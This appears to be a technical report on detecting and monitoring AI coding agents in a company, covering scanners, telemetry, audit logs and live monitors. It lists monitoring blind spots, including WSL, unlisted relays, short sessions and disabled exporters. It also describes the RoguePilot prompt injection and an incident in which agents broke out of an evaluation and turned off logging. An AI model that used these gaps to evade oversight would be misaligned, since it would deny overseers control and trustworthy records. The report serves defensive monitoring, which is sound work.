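Canale and Soulis compared two agents on the same workstation. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. Its process ran from a recognisable install path, had started two kinds of command shell, and was connected to an address range that Anthropic reserves for its API. The machine also held a launcher script, a package, two versions of an editor extension, settings folders and a recently changed project history. The other agent, a short Python script, left evidence in two layers, a connection to the same address range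 and a command shell.

A vendor's product is easier to find than a script because its installer, its settings and usually a record of its past work leave files behind. A script runs through the Python interpreter, so Windows records that `python.exe` ran, as it does for every other Python program. Once the script stops, a scanner has very little to find.

### Behavioural twins

An agent keeps a connection open and runs commands between messages, but this behaviour isn't enough to identify such a script because ordinary software does the same. For example, `npm install`, which developers use to add packages to a project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run the packages' install scripts in a shell.

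Canale and Soulis turn this into a short argument. For a program *p*, let β(*p*) be its behaviour: its process tree, the kinds of command it runs, and the number and timing of its connections. Let ι(*p*) be the identities involved, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if

β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

If an agent *a* and a non-agent *b* behave identically, a detector *f* that uses only behaviour must return *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm. Such a pair is easy to make by taking an agent script that polls a model and pipes commands into a shell, and pointing a copy at a package index instead.

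The proof is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say, so its importance depends on how often real programs come close to being twins. They also concede that real agents and real automation may differ in ways that a richer detector could use, such as the rhythm of a model's streamed reply or the delay between the end of a reply and the next command. These features count as behaviour under the paper's definition, and its argument does not rule out a detector that uses them. Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules about process trees and connections.

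Identity alone has the opposite weakness. A connection to a model provider shows that a program uses a model, but a chat window does that too. The detector therefore checks first whether a process is connected to a model, and then whether it is also running commands. It recognises model services from a catalogue of 184 hosts and address ranges, and named products from a list of 39.

### The test on one workstation

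Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most of them kept a shell open for harmless commands and contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key, so the service refused each call and charged nothing. Three other programs were AI components but not agents: an MCP server, a program with a module named like those that run local models, and a client that called a model but had no tools. The nine benign workloads were three counterparts of the agents, five ordinary developer tasks, and a loop of version-control commands that had inherited a setting for a model's address.

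Each case ran for about half a minute, during which their detector scanned three times. They ran each case five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times as administrator. They compared the detector with a search for known program names and with two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell below it. The broad rule flagged any process with those two features. In the table, a case counts as flagged if it was flagged in most of the five ordinary-user runs.

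| Method | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They missed the agent that used a local model, which had no outside connection, and the one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Matching program names was bound to score zero, because none of the synthetic agents had a product name.

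The results for the twins were almost certain in advance, so the results for ordinary software are more informative. The rules flagged one of the five developer tasks. On the workstation, the broad rule also flagged Visual Studio Code and the Windows desktop program. A rule that flags a popular editor would be useless in a company of 300 developers, but the test doesn't show how many false alarms a better behavioural detector would raise.

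With ordinary user rights, the detector found ten of the 12 agents in all five runs. It found the OpenAI agent and an agent that worked intermittently in three runs each, for 56 of a possible 60 detections. With administrator rights, it found the OpenAI agent every time but never found the intermittent one, so it detected 11 of the 12 agents. It found all three AI components with both sets of rights.

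These results overstate how well the detector works, and Canale and Soulis explain why. They ran every scan within seconds of the agent starting, when the evidence was freshest. They had also corrected the detector after it failed on five of the cases, so those cases show little more than that the corrections work. And they counted any finding of AI use as a detection. If they had required both a model connection and a shell, 10 of the 12 agents would have counted.

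The sample is also very small. Even if the nine benign workloads were a random selection of what developers do, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in three. The test gives good evidence about which kinds of agent a scanner can detect, but not about the rates a company should expect.

### What the detector missed

Separate experiments measured what happens when conditions are less favourable. The right-hand column suggests where else a company could look.

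| Type of agent | Result | Reason | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected for minutes to a provider on a shared delivery network | Identified in 168 of 288 scans over six minutes | The machine forgets which name belonged to the address | Continuous DNS logs |
| Connected only part of the time | Detected in 15 of 40 scans at random moments | Most scans fell between connections | More frequent scans, continuous logs |
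| Finished after five seconds | Never detected | It had stopped before the scan | Continuous process logs |
| Using a relay that the catalogue does not list | Never detected | Nothing identified the relay as a model service | Network logs, the relay's owner |
| Running in WSL 2, a Linux system inside Windows | Never detected | Its processes are invisible from Windows | A scan inside Linux, network logs |

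An address on a shared delivery network doesn't identify the service behind it, so the detector looks for the service's name in the DNS cache, where Windows keeps the names it has recently looked up. The entries for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq lasted between two and five minutes. OpenAI's lasted a minute at most, and in one of three trials the detector never identified the connection. An agent that stays connected for an hour doesn't look the name up again, so an hourly scan will usually fail to identify its provider. Anthropic's addresses are reserved, so the detector can identify them without the cache.

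Scanning takes little computing time. A scan took about 154 milliseconds (168 when run as administrator) and used 0.4 seconds of processor time across several cores. Hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

The detector produces one finding per tool and user. Each finding records a level (from highest to lowest, "active", "recent", "installed" or "residue"), a degree of confidence, and whether the tool is approved. A finding calls for action if the tool is unapproved, its level is "installed" or higher, and the confidence is medium or high. "Active" means only that a process is running. When run as administrator, the detector reported background services of two desktop products as active, although these services run whether or not anybody uses the product.

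Under the matching rule, a finding counts as approved if either its tool or the host it contacts is on the list. If the invented company added its provider's host to the list, a home-made script calling that host could also count as approved. It would be safer to list the agent by name, and to list a host only if every program that calls it is acceptable.

Other scanners use a wider range of clues. Cisco's *AI Discovery* describes 15 kinds, including shell history, package lists and the names (never the values) of variables that hold keys. Cisco's scanner gives each signal a confidence score. Continuous scanning is off by default, and Cisco advises getting approval from the company's privacy team before using the broader modes. A separate registry of approved MCP servers and skills (instruction bundles for agents) can block anything unlisted. Using more kinds of clues should reduce misses,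 but Cisco's documentation contains no error rates to compare with the workstation test.

### How often to scan

Suppose a scanner runs once an hour and detects any agent running at that moment. A five-minute session that starts at a random time has a probability of 5/60, or about 8%, of being under way during a scan. For ten independent sessions of that length, the probability of catching at least one is

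1 − (55/60)¹⁰ ≈ 58%.

| Length of session | Hourly scan, one session | Hourly scan, at least one of ten | Scan every 5 minutes, one session | Scan every 5 minutes, at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

The 58% is the chance of learning that the agent exists. On average the scanner records fewer than one of the ten sessions, so hourly scans are much better for finding agents than for counting what they do. The calculation matters mostly for homemade scripts, because a packaged product leaves settings and history that a scan can find the next day.

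Real agents may also be harder to catch than the table implies. The intermittent agent in Canale and Soulis's experiment was detectable in 15 of 40 scans while it was running. If a five-minute session is visible for the same share of the time, hourly scanning has about a 3% chance of catching it, and about a 27% chance of catching at least one of ten such sessions.

It is also generous to assume that each scan has an independent chance of finding an agent. A scanner that always runs on the hour will miss an agent that runs at a quarter past, however many weeks the company waits. Something similar happened on the workstation, where all five administrator runs missed the intermittent agent because both the scans and the agent ran at regular times. Starting each scan at a random minute removes the problem without adding scans.

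Scanning every five minutes would use about two minutes of processor time per laptop per day, at the rate measured on the workstation. That seems reasonable for catching nearly every session of five minutes or more whose evidence stays visible. It would catch few scripts that run for only seconds.

The company needs continuous logging for those. Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, can record every new process, network connection and DNS query, along with the process responsible. A security team could then flag any process that looks up a model provider's name and afterwards starts a shell. This rule applies the same two tests as the scanner, but it doesn't depend on timing or on the DNS cache. However, logging produces a large volume of events to collect and store, and it doesn't record configuration or installed software. The rule also still needs a list of model services, so it would also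 miss an unknown relay. Canale and Soulis regard continuous logging and scanning as complementary, although they did not test the logging. A company could sensibly scan every laptop and introduce continuous logging first on machines that hold sensitive credentials.

### Network logs and encrypted traffic

Network logs can cover machines that have no scanner, including build servers and Linux systems running inside Windows. A web proxy, through which a company routes its traffic, records the hosts that each machine contacts, and a discovery product compares those hosts with a catalogue of applications. Canale and Soulis give the example of Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps, which lists more than 31,000 applications and cannot discover any that are missing from the list.

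An ordinary proxy log shows the connection but not the program behind it, so an approved agent and an unapproved script that call the same provider look alike. Laptops outside the office may bypass the proxy. A recent standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name that encrypted connections used to reveal, though DNS queries and IP addresses can still reveal it.

Global Secure Access, a Microsoft network product, can trace agent traffic to a user, device and process. Its agent discovery was also in preview in June 2026. Only customers who already run the product in full get coverage "without deploying anything new", as Microsoft puts it. To find agents on a laptop, a company needs the Global Secure Access client on it, a policy that forwards its internet traffic, and TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic to examine it and then encrypts it again. This is the most expensive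 of the five searches and also the most intrusive, because prompts and source code pass through the inspection service in readable form.

Microsoft says its discovery can find unmanaged agents such as Ollama. That presumably works when Ollama contacts the internet, for instance to download a model. An agent that sends all its questions to a model already on the laptop would produce no such traffic.

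Matching network findings depends on what the company has registered or listed. Global Secure Access sorts agents by registration, so an approved agent that nobody registered will appear as a shadow agent. With an ordinary proxy log, the team has to match by host. Canale and Soulis's catalogue lists separate hosts for GitHub Copilot's personal, business and enterprise plans, so the log can reveal a personal subscription. But the catalogue lists only one host for Anthropic's API, so the host name doesn't show whether a call came from a personal account or the company's.

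Encrypted traffic can reveal which agent produced it, as well as where it is going. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that identifies agents from the size and timing of packets, without decryption. The researchers wrote prompts that made each agent use its main functions, counted the packets and bytes in short slices of time, and trained a neural network on the patterns. A web search, for example, produces one burst of traffic for retrieving pages and another for the summary.

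AgentPrint distinguished 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.866 in a test where all the traffic came from those agents. F1 combines precision (the share of identifications that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found), with a maximum of 1. When the researchers added agents the system had not been trained on, the median score stayed above 0.80.

The result supports the limit that Canale and Soulis conceded, because timing and volume carry information that their two simple rules ignored. It doesn't show that a company could find agents this way. Zhang and colleagues studied agents hosted on a provider's website, such as customised versions of ChatGPT, and assumed that the user talked to one agent at a time with no other web activity mixed in. They distinguished agents from one another, whereas a security team has to distinguish them from package downloads, backups and video calls.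 The company would also need somewhere to capture the traffic and a model trained to recognise the agents it cares about, and it would get a probability rather than the name of a process.

The loss of privacy could be considerable too. The same researchers tried to infer people's occupations, sorted into 12 categories, from the mix of agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct category was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses if the categories were equally common. An employer already knows its staff's occupations, but Zhang and colleagues warn that similar methods might reveal health conditions or political views. A company that only wants to know which agents are running would do better to spend the money on reading the provider's console and scanning the laptops more often.

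## Collecting session records in one place

Scans and network logs can show that an agent exists, but they show little about what it did. To find that out, a company needs records of the agent's sessions. A single action can leave traces in half a dozen systems. Suppose a developer at the invented company asks Claude Code to clear out old test data. The agent runs a shell command that deletes a storage bucket (a named container for files) from the company's Amazon cloud account, and the bucket turns out to have held customer invoices. The security team wants to know which session deleted the bucket, who is responsible for that session, and whether anyone approved the command.

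### One command, six records

Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the developer's laptop, including her requests, the model's replies, and the commands and their output. This is probably the fullest account of the session. But she can edit or delete the file, and Anthropic says Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default.

If the company has turned on telemetry, the agent also sends one event when the command gets permission to run and another when it finishes. The gateway's log shows the model calls before and after the command, if the agent uses the gateway. On the laptop, an endpoint log such as Sysmon's shows Claude Code starting a shell and the shell starting Amazon's command-line program. GitHub's log shows nothing because no code changed, but it would show a commit if the agent had committed its clean-up script. Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, records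 which credential was used to request the bucket's deletion and whether Amazon allowed it.

Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) proposes three questions for any such record: who controls the program that writes it, whether it is complete, and whether it shows an attempt or an outcome. Kovrr sells software that joins agent records to other logs, so it gains if customers find agent telemetry insufficient, but the questions are useful whatever software a company buys.

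| Record | Who writes it? | Is it complete? | Attempt or outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local transcript | The agent, in a file its user can edit | Usually, until someone deletes it | The attempt, and the output that came back |
| Agent telemetry | The agent | Only what the company has switched on, and perhaps only a sample of that | The attempt, and sometimes the output |
| Gateway log | The gateway | Only for calls that pass through it | The model call |
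| Endpoint log | The operating system or a security product | For programs started, but not for actions inside the agent's own process | That a program ran |
| Code-host log | The code host | For actions on the host | The outcome, for code |
| Cloud audit log | The cloud provider | For administrative actions, by default | The outcome |

The cloud log is the best of these records, but it is incomplete by default. Kovrr notes that CloudTrail keeps every management event, such as the deletion of a bucket, but logs access to individual files only if the customer opts in and pays per event. With the default settings, the security team would learn that the bucket had been deleted but not which invoices were in it.

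Agent telemetry is weak evidence of outcomes because they are determined outside the agent's process. Kovrr points out that a harmless command and one that deletes production data produce events with the same structure and the same success flag. Its example is RoguePilot, an attack that Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, in which hidden text in a GitHub issue led Copilot to check out a crafted change and leak an access token. Kovrr argues that this checkout looks like any other in Copilot's telemetry. A command's output often helps show what happened. For example, Amazon's program prints an error if it lacks permission. But the recorded output is still the agent's copy of what another program printed.

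The details of a tool call exist in more than one place, although Kovrr claims there is exactly one. The transcript has them, and a good endpoint product records command lines, as Kovrr acknowledges elsewhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, each request to the model contains the whole conversation so far, including the results of earlier commands. A gateway that stores full requests therefore has the command too.

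### What the main agents send

Most of the well-known coding agents can send their telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard from 2019 designed for monitoring ordinary software. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* describes three kinds of data. Metrics are numbers tracked over time, such as tokens used. Events, which OpenTelemetry sends as logs, record single moments, such as a user accepting an edit. Traces arrange a session's timed steps, called spans, in a tree, with the model calls and commands that a request led to branching from that request. The company using the agents runs a collector, a server that receives the data and forwards it to storage, often to a SIEM, a system security teams use to search logs from many sources and set alerts.

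Someone has to turn on the export. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, and Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, which covers Copilot in Visual Studio Code.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to a collector | Off by default | Off by default | Off by default |
| Prompts, once export is on | Length only | Length only | Left out |
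| Command output | Size only | A snippet | Left out |
| Permission decisions | Accepted or rejected, and by what route | Approved or denied, by a setting or by the user | Hook results, and edits the user accepted or rejected |

With Claude Code's defaults, the collector would receive an event showing that a shell command ran successfully in a given session and how long it took, but not the command itself. An administrator can include the command by setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. Recording the command's output requires another setting, and the output goes into traces, a beta feature with its own switches. Codex sends events in batches and sends any remaining events at shutdown, so a session that crashes could lose its last few.

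One configuration rarely covers every session. Anthropic explains that a managed settings file on developers' laptops does not configure cloud sessions. Claude Tag's Slack sessions take their telemetry settings only from their cloud environment's variables, and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has its own monitoring form in the administrator's console. A company that turns on telemetry only for laptops will therefore receive no events from cloud, Slack or Cowork sessions.

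Vendors' documents also differ on whether a developer can override the managed configuration. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) says that a managed value "always wins" over environment variables. Microsoft writes that environment variables can override most managed telemetry values in the Copilot Chat extension, and advises administrators to remove conflicting variables from their machines. Microsoft's page is more specific, so a company should assume that an override is possible until it has tried one and found that it doesn't work.

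### Kovrr's field test

Kovrr connected five agents to a collector and gave them the same task across six sessions. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Cowork.

Four of the five agents recorded the shell command and its output. This shows what the agents can send, but a company may receive less, since Claude Code leaves out both by default. Kovrr reports that Codex sent the command's full output, whereas OpenAI documents only a snippet. Both may be right if the output was short enough to fit in the snippet.

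OpenTelemetry has a shared naming convention for AI systems, so a search written for one vendor's agent should work for another's. In Kovrr's test, the share of span attributes (the named fields attached to each step) that used the convention's prefix ranged from 5% to 100% across agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not set the convention's token fields, and its own `input_tokens` field leaves out cached text that the convention includes. A rule that searches for the standard token fields therefore finds nothing in Claude Code's records and gives no error. Kovrr's percentage measures only naming, so an agent that sent three standard fields and nothing else would score 100%.

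Even clients from the same vendor can report data differently. According to AWS's *Analyzing GitHub Copilot Usage with CloudWatch and OpenTelemetry*, the editor extension reports as `copilot-chat` with about 20 metrics, while the command-line program reports as `github-copilot` with five. A dashboard that filters on one name misses the other client. The names may also change. Kovrr found that the convention for AI has had no releases and that all 188 of its stability labels read "development". It advises companies to pin the version that their alert rules rely on.

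None of the 67 attributes that Kovrr checked in the convention covers human approvals. Four of the five agents record approvals under their own field names, so a company that kept only the standard fields would lose those records. The documentation for Claude Code and Codex confirms that they record approvals this way. Copilot CLI, which followed the convention most closely, recorded no approvals in the test, although Microsoft says that traces from its Copilot sessions include permissions.

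Kovrr also found that two products behaved differently from their documentation. Copilot CLI was supposed to disable export over an unencrypted connection, but it exported 407 kilobytes, including prompts, and logged no warning. Cowork included the text of prompts in one client and removed it in another under the same administrator settings. Each behavior was observed once, in software that changes weekly, but a company can repeat the checks in an afternoon by reading what its own collector receives.

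No agent in the test tried to avoid being recorded, and Kovrr did not try to override telemetry settings imposed by an administrator. It based its conclusions about tampering on the software's design. As a warning, it cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation. By Kovrr's account, the intruder carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, joined the internal network with an option that turned logging off, and kept its working data in memory instead of on disk.

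### GitHub's session list and stream

A code host can keep session records that nobody can alter from a laptop. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* describes a page that shows enterprise owners the three most recent agent sessions and links to all sessions from the last 24 hours. Owners can filter sessions by agent type and task state, such as completed or in progress, and the search also covers third-party agents. The list is useful for seeing current activity, but it leaves out sessions from more than 24 hours ago.

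The audit log covers older activity, going back 180 days. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, it records the action, the person who initiated it, a marker showing that an agent carried it out and, if a session produced the event, the session's identifier. The security team can use these fields to answer most of its questions about a pull request. But the log doesn't include activity in local clients, such as the prompts a developer sends from her own machine.

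In July 2026 GitHub began to fill this gap with a feature that streams prompts, responses and tool calls from the cloud agent, the command-line program and the supported editors (*Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). It is open to enterprises that manage their staff's accounts or keep their data in a chosen region. Each record is a request to Copilot's service or a response from it, so GitHub presumably writes it on its own servers, where the developer and her agent can't reach it. The record still shows what the agent attempted.

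A company can stream the records to its SIEM as they arrive or fetch the last 48 hours on demand. Fetching is riskier because records are permanently lost if successful fetches are too far apart. If a daily job succeeds at 6 p.m. on Friday but fails over the weekend and next succeeds at 9 a.m. on Monday, the company loses the 15 hours of records up to 9 a.m. on Saturday. Streaming has smaller problems. GitHub cuts the text of a record to fit a one-megabyte limit and marks it as truncated. The documented fields also include a user and a request identifier but no session identifier, so grouping the records into sessions may require searching inside the text.

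### Joining the records

The security team reconstructs the deletion by working backwards from the cloud log. CloudTrail shows that a credential was used to delete the bucket at 14:02:07, and the company's identity system shows that the credential belongs to the developer. The endpoint log on her laptop shows that Amazon's program started one second before the deletion, as a descendant of Claude Code's process. Claude Code's telemetry shows a shell command finishing at 14:02:08 and includes the session's identifier. The transcript with that identifier contains her request. Different programs wrote these records, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than any one of them.

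| Link | What it connects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Transcript, telemetry, some code-host events | Products use separate identifiers, and the cloud log has none of them |
| User | Telemetry, code host, identity system | Some sessions have no personal account |
| Machine | Endpoint log, and telemetry that includes a machine name | Cloud sessions run elsewhere |
| Credential | Cloud log, the system that issued the credential | Several people or agents may share it |
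| Time | Every record | Clocks differ, and busy systems log many events per second |

Whether a session record identifies the user depends on how the agent signs in. Claude Code attaches an email address to its events when the developer uses a Claude account. With an API key, or through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, it sends only session and installation identifiers, so the company has to add the user's name itself. Claude Tag sessions use an identity that the whole organisation shares.

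Claude Code records whether a person, a hook or a setting allowed a command. If the developer chose "don't ask again", it records later matching commands in an interactive session as allowed by "config", the same value it uses for company policy. An investigator who sees "config" therefore cannot tell whether anyone ever looked at a command of that kind.

Code changes are easier to trace to a Claude Code session than bucket deletions are. When a session makes a commit, its detailed telemetry can include the commit's identifier, which the code host also stores, but no comparable identifier links a session to a bucket deletion.

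Agent transcripts can be hard to match to gateway records because some requests never pass through the gateway. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) spent 93 days running a tool that combined a gateway's log with the transcripts of four coding agents. The gateway had recorded only 91 of the 6,775 requests in the transcripts. The other 98.7% came from sessions that used a personal subscription login and bypassed the gateway. This was one small group with 51 sessions, and a company that blocks direct calls to providers would record a larger share.

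Where both records existed, Hou and colleagues matched them on time, model name and token counts. They have not measured how often this matching goes wrong. In a separate trace of 60 requests, the gateway logged the model as MiniMax-M2.7, which its routing rule had picked, while Claude Code recorded Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its transcript. Requiring the model names to agree would reject all 60 pairs.

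A shared identifier avoids the guessing. Claude Code can add one to each model request, but a company that connects through a custom gateway has to switch this on, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. Fiddler AI's *Internal Coding Agent Monitoring*, a vendor's guide, recommends the same approach, but its sample configuration puts the identifier in a setting for headers sent to the telemetry collector, so the gateway would probably never receive it.

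### Shared accounts

The reconstruction worked because the credential belonged to one person. Many companies instead give their agents a shared service account for deployments, and CloudTrail then identifies only the account. The team has to use timestamps to match each deployment to a session.

Let 20 sessions share the account, each running a cloud command every five minutes on average, at random moments. If the clocks agree only to within ten seconds either way, the 20-second window around the deletion contains on average

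19 × 20/300 ≈ 1.3

commands from the other sessions, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−1.27), or about 28%. If the clocks agree to within one second, the chance rises to 88%. Accurate clocks are therefore a cheap improvement. Knowing what each command was helps more, because few of them delete buckets.

Even a single match doesn't prove who did it, because a home-made script that sends no telemetry or a person with the password could have used the same account at that moment. Kovrr recommends reporting the set of possible actors, and that set should include those that leave no records of their own. The lasting fix is to issue each session its own short-lived credential and log who received it.

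### When a stream goes quiet

A session that sends no telemetry is undetermined, because the collector can't distinguish an idle agent from a broken or disabled exporter. For example, Claude Code can run a script to fetch the collector's password, and if the script fails, no telemetry arrives from that session until the script works again. The developer may not notice, because the agent keeps working. Anthropic notes that a code repository's settings can also turn off one kind of data, such as events, unless managed settings or the developer's own launch settings fix the value. Metrics would then still arrive, but the events that matter in an investigation would not, so a company needs a separate alert for each kind of data.

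Alerting whenever a single developer sends no session records for a day produces many false alarms. If each of the 300 developers starts an average of six sessions per working day, at random times, the chance that a given developer starts none that day is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, and the company gets about one false alarm every day or two. At an average of two sessions a day, the chance is 13.5%, which means about 40 false alarms daily, before counting holidays. If a whole team of ten sends no records for a day, the cause is almost certainly a fault, but a team alert won't detect one developer who has switched off her exporter.

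For individuals, it works better to compare the telemetry with a record that the agent does not write.

| Agent's process | Model calls at the gateway | Most likely explanation for silent telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Not running | None | Nobody is using the agent on that machine |
| Running | None | The agent is idle, or its calls go round the gateway |
| Running | Continuing | The exporter has broken, or someone has disabled it |

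To tell a broken exporter from a disabled one, someone has to check the machine, where Claude Code can write export errors to a debug log. The company should also log changes to telemetry settings, as Kovrr suggests.

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. A healthy program sends one even when it has no work, so a missing heartbeat is a sign that the program may have failed. But a heartbeat proves only that its sender can still report. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) keeps heartbeats separate from evidence about actions. In AZOWL, a framework for running agents, a "runner" is a program that accepts a task and starts an agent to do it. The fleet view shows when each runner last reported. Other records show who could assign the task, which runner held it, exactly what a person approved,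 and what receipt the affected service returned.

Hong's tests show why the records need to be separate. One runner on a deployed PC claimed a task and then logged an error from its model, and there was no receipt for any work. It could still have looked healthy in a list of heartbeats. In a laboratory test, a person approved a delivery and somebody then changed the address. The approval did not cover the new address, and the system sent nothing. Another test showed that a missing receipt doesn't prove that nothing happened. The service made a change, but the experimenters killed the worker before it received confirmation. After a restart, the system recovered the original receipt if the service offered a way to look it up, and otherwise stopped for a person to investigate.

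The evidence comes from the framework's own developer and consists of 28 synthetic runs and some observations of deployed systems. The synthetic runs tested each condition once and used mock services for every protected write. A comparison application built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agent workflows, also blocked unapproved changes. The tests support keeping these records apart, which a company could do without AZOWL.

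### How much content to keep

The invented company could answer many of its questions from metadata: which session, which user, which tool, when, and whether it succeeded. An administrator can switch on user and machine names in Copilot's telemetry without collecting prompts, responses or tool content. According to Microsoft's page, this option works for only one of the two ways agents run in Visual Studio Code, but GitHub says it works for both, so a company should check that the names appear in its telemetry.

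Session content, unlike metadata, would show which command deleted the bucket, but it can also contain secrets. Developers paste passwords into prompts, agents read files that contain keys, and commands can include credentials. A collector that stores full content gradually becomes one of the company's most valuable targets for attackers. Removing secrets afterwards is error-prone. Claude Code's prompt events, for example, carry the text in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a filter that removes only one still leaves the text in the other. Turning on prompt logging also turns on logging of the model's responses, unless the administrator sets a separate switch. In Codex, snippets of command output may contain secrets even when prompts are hidden.

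A company could match the detail to the risk, as Chan and colleagues advised, by collecting metadata for every session and commands only for sessions that hold production credentials, and by keeping the content for a much shorter time. GitHub's stream includes full prompts and responses, so a company that wants only metadata would have to discard the text on arrival. Volume is another reason to collect less. In Kovrr's test, Codex produced 2.7 megabytes for a four-step task. At that rate, 3,000 sessions a day would produce about 8 gigabytes a day, or 2 terabytes over 250 working days, and real sessions are often longer.

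Metadata can also be used to watch employees. Claude Code's active-time metric, for example, includes the time users spend typing and reading responses. Hou and colleagues warn that managers may use counts of retries and costs per developer to rank people. They propose opt-in collection, a minimum group size for reports, limits on how long raw transcripts are kept, and a ban on individual performance ranking. Opt-in collection would defeat security monitoring because people with something to hide would decline. The other safeguards are compatible with security monitoring, and a company could require a small set of security fields while keeping the collection of coaching data voluntary.

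Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to keep any of its automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Kovrr at one point describes this as the minimum for AI system logs in general, which is too broad. An agent that repairs tests would not normally be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would be. An AI system that uses agent logs to evaluate developers might be too, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring workers' performance.

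The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Companies that expect to fall under the rule should check their defaults now. Claude Code's 30 days for local transcripts is far too short, and GitHub's 180 days is just short, because six calendar months last at least 181 days. Records from different sources can also be joined only for as long as the shortest retention period among them. If a company keeps telemetry for a year but cloud logs for 90 days, then in the fourth month it can still see that a command ran but can no longer check what the command changed.

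## Reading live sessions, processes and network ports

Stored records show what an agent did, usually some time afterward. Before the invented company revokes a credential or restarts a build server, it also needs to know which agents are running at that moment. A live view shows this by repeatedly reading a machine's state.

One example is abtop, an open-source program whose repository dates from March 2026, according to ecosyste.ms' *graykode/abtop*. It runs in a terminal on macOS, Linux or Windows and covers Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, another coding agent. Developers normally use it to monitor their own sessions, but a tool that monitored 360 machines would use much the same methods and make much the same mistakes.

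### How abtop builds its view

*abtop 0.3.8* displays a developer's running Claude Code sessions. According to its design notes, it lists the running processes every two seconds and picks out those whose program name matches a supported agent. It then looks for a small session file that Claude Code creates at the start and deletes on a normal exit. The file gives the agent's process number, session identifier, folder and start time. abtop uses these details to find the transcript, then reads the model, the token counts and the latest tool call from it.

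abtop follows the parent process IDs in the process list to find what the agent has started. If the agent opened a shell and the shell started a web server, both appear under the session. About every ten seconds, abtop also finds the listening ports and matches each one to a process. The developer might then see one row for `billing`, with the status "working", the latest action (a file edit), a Node.js process and port 3000. Other panels show code changes and the account's remaining quota.

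This is more useful than a bare process list, which would show four or five programs that look unrelated. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not documented the files as stable interfaces, so an update to either agent could cause abtop to show blank fields or miss sessions. Agents that abtop doesn't support never appear, and a user can hide a supported one with a line in the configuration file.

An early version also hid some sessions by mistake. To give each session a short title, abtop calls Claude Code with the option `--print`, which runs a request without the interactive screen. To keep these calls out of its list, *abtop 0.1.0* dropped any running session whose command contained that option. Scripts and build jobs use the same option, so the filter could remove the unattended sessions that a security team most wants to see. The code in *abtop 0.4.7* can check whether abtop started the process.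 According to the comments, this avoids dropping users' other non-interactive sessions. A company can test any monitor for this error by starting an agent from a script and checking that it appears.

### Working, waiting or idle

GitHub runs its cloud sessions, so it can report their status from its own system. GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* lists seven statuses: queued, in progress, completed, failed, idle waiting for user, timed out and cancelled. A monitor on a laptop can only infer a session's status from what it observes outside the session.

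*abtop 0.1.0* marks a session as done if the agent's process is no longer running. If the process is running, abtop marks the agent as working when its transcript changed less than 30 seconds ago, when its own process is above 1% processor use, or when any descendant process is above 5%. Otherwise, it marks the agent as waiting. The table applies this rule to some ordinary situations.

| What is happening | Inferred status | Correct? |
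|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote to its transcript 20 seconds ago and the model is composing a reply | Working | Yes |
| The model takes two minutes to reply, and the agent uses almost no processor time | Waiting | No |
| A test suite runs for five minutes and keeps the processor busy | Working | Yes |
| A command waits five minutes for a slow remote server | Waiting | No |
| The agent asked for permission ten seconds ago | Working | No |
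| The developer is at lunch, and a web server under the agent is busy | Working | No |

The thirty-second window is a compromise. A similar monitor, *agtop 2.4.8*, uses the same window because an agent waiting for a tool's result may write nothing for tens of seconds. A longer window would cover more of these pauses but would also show finished work as current for longer.

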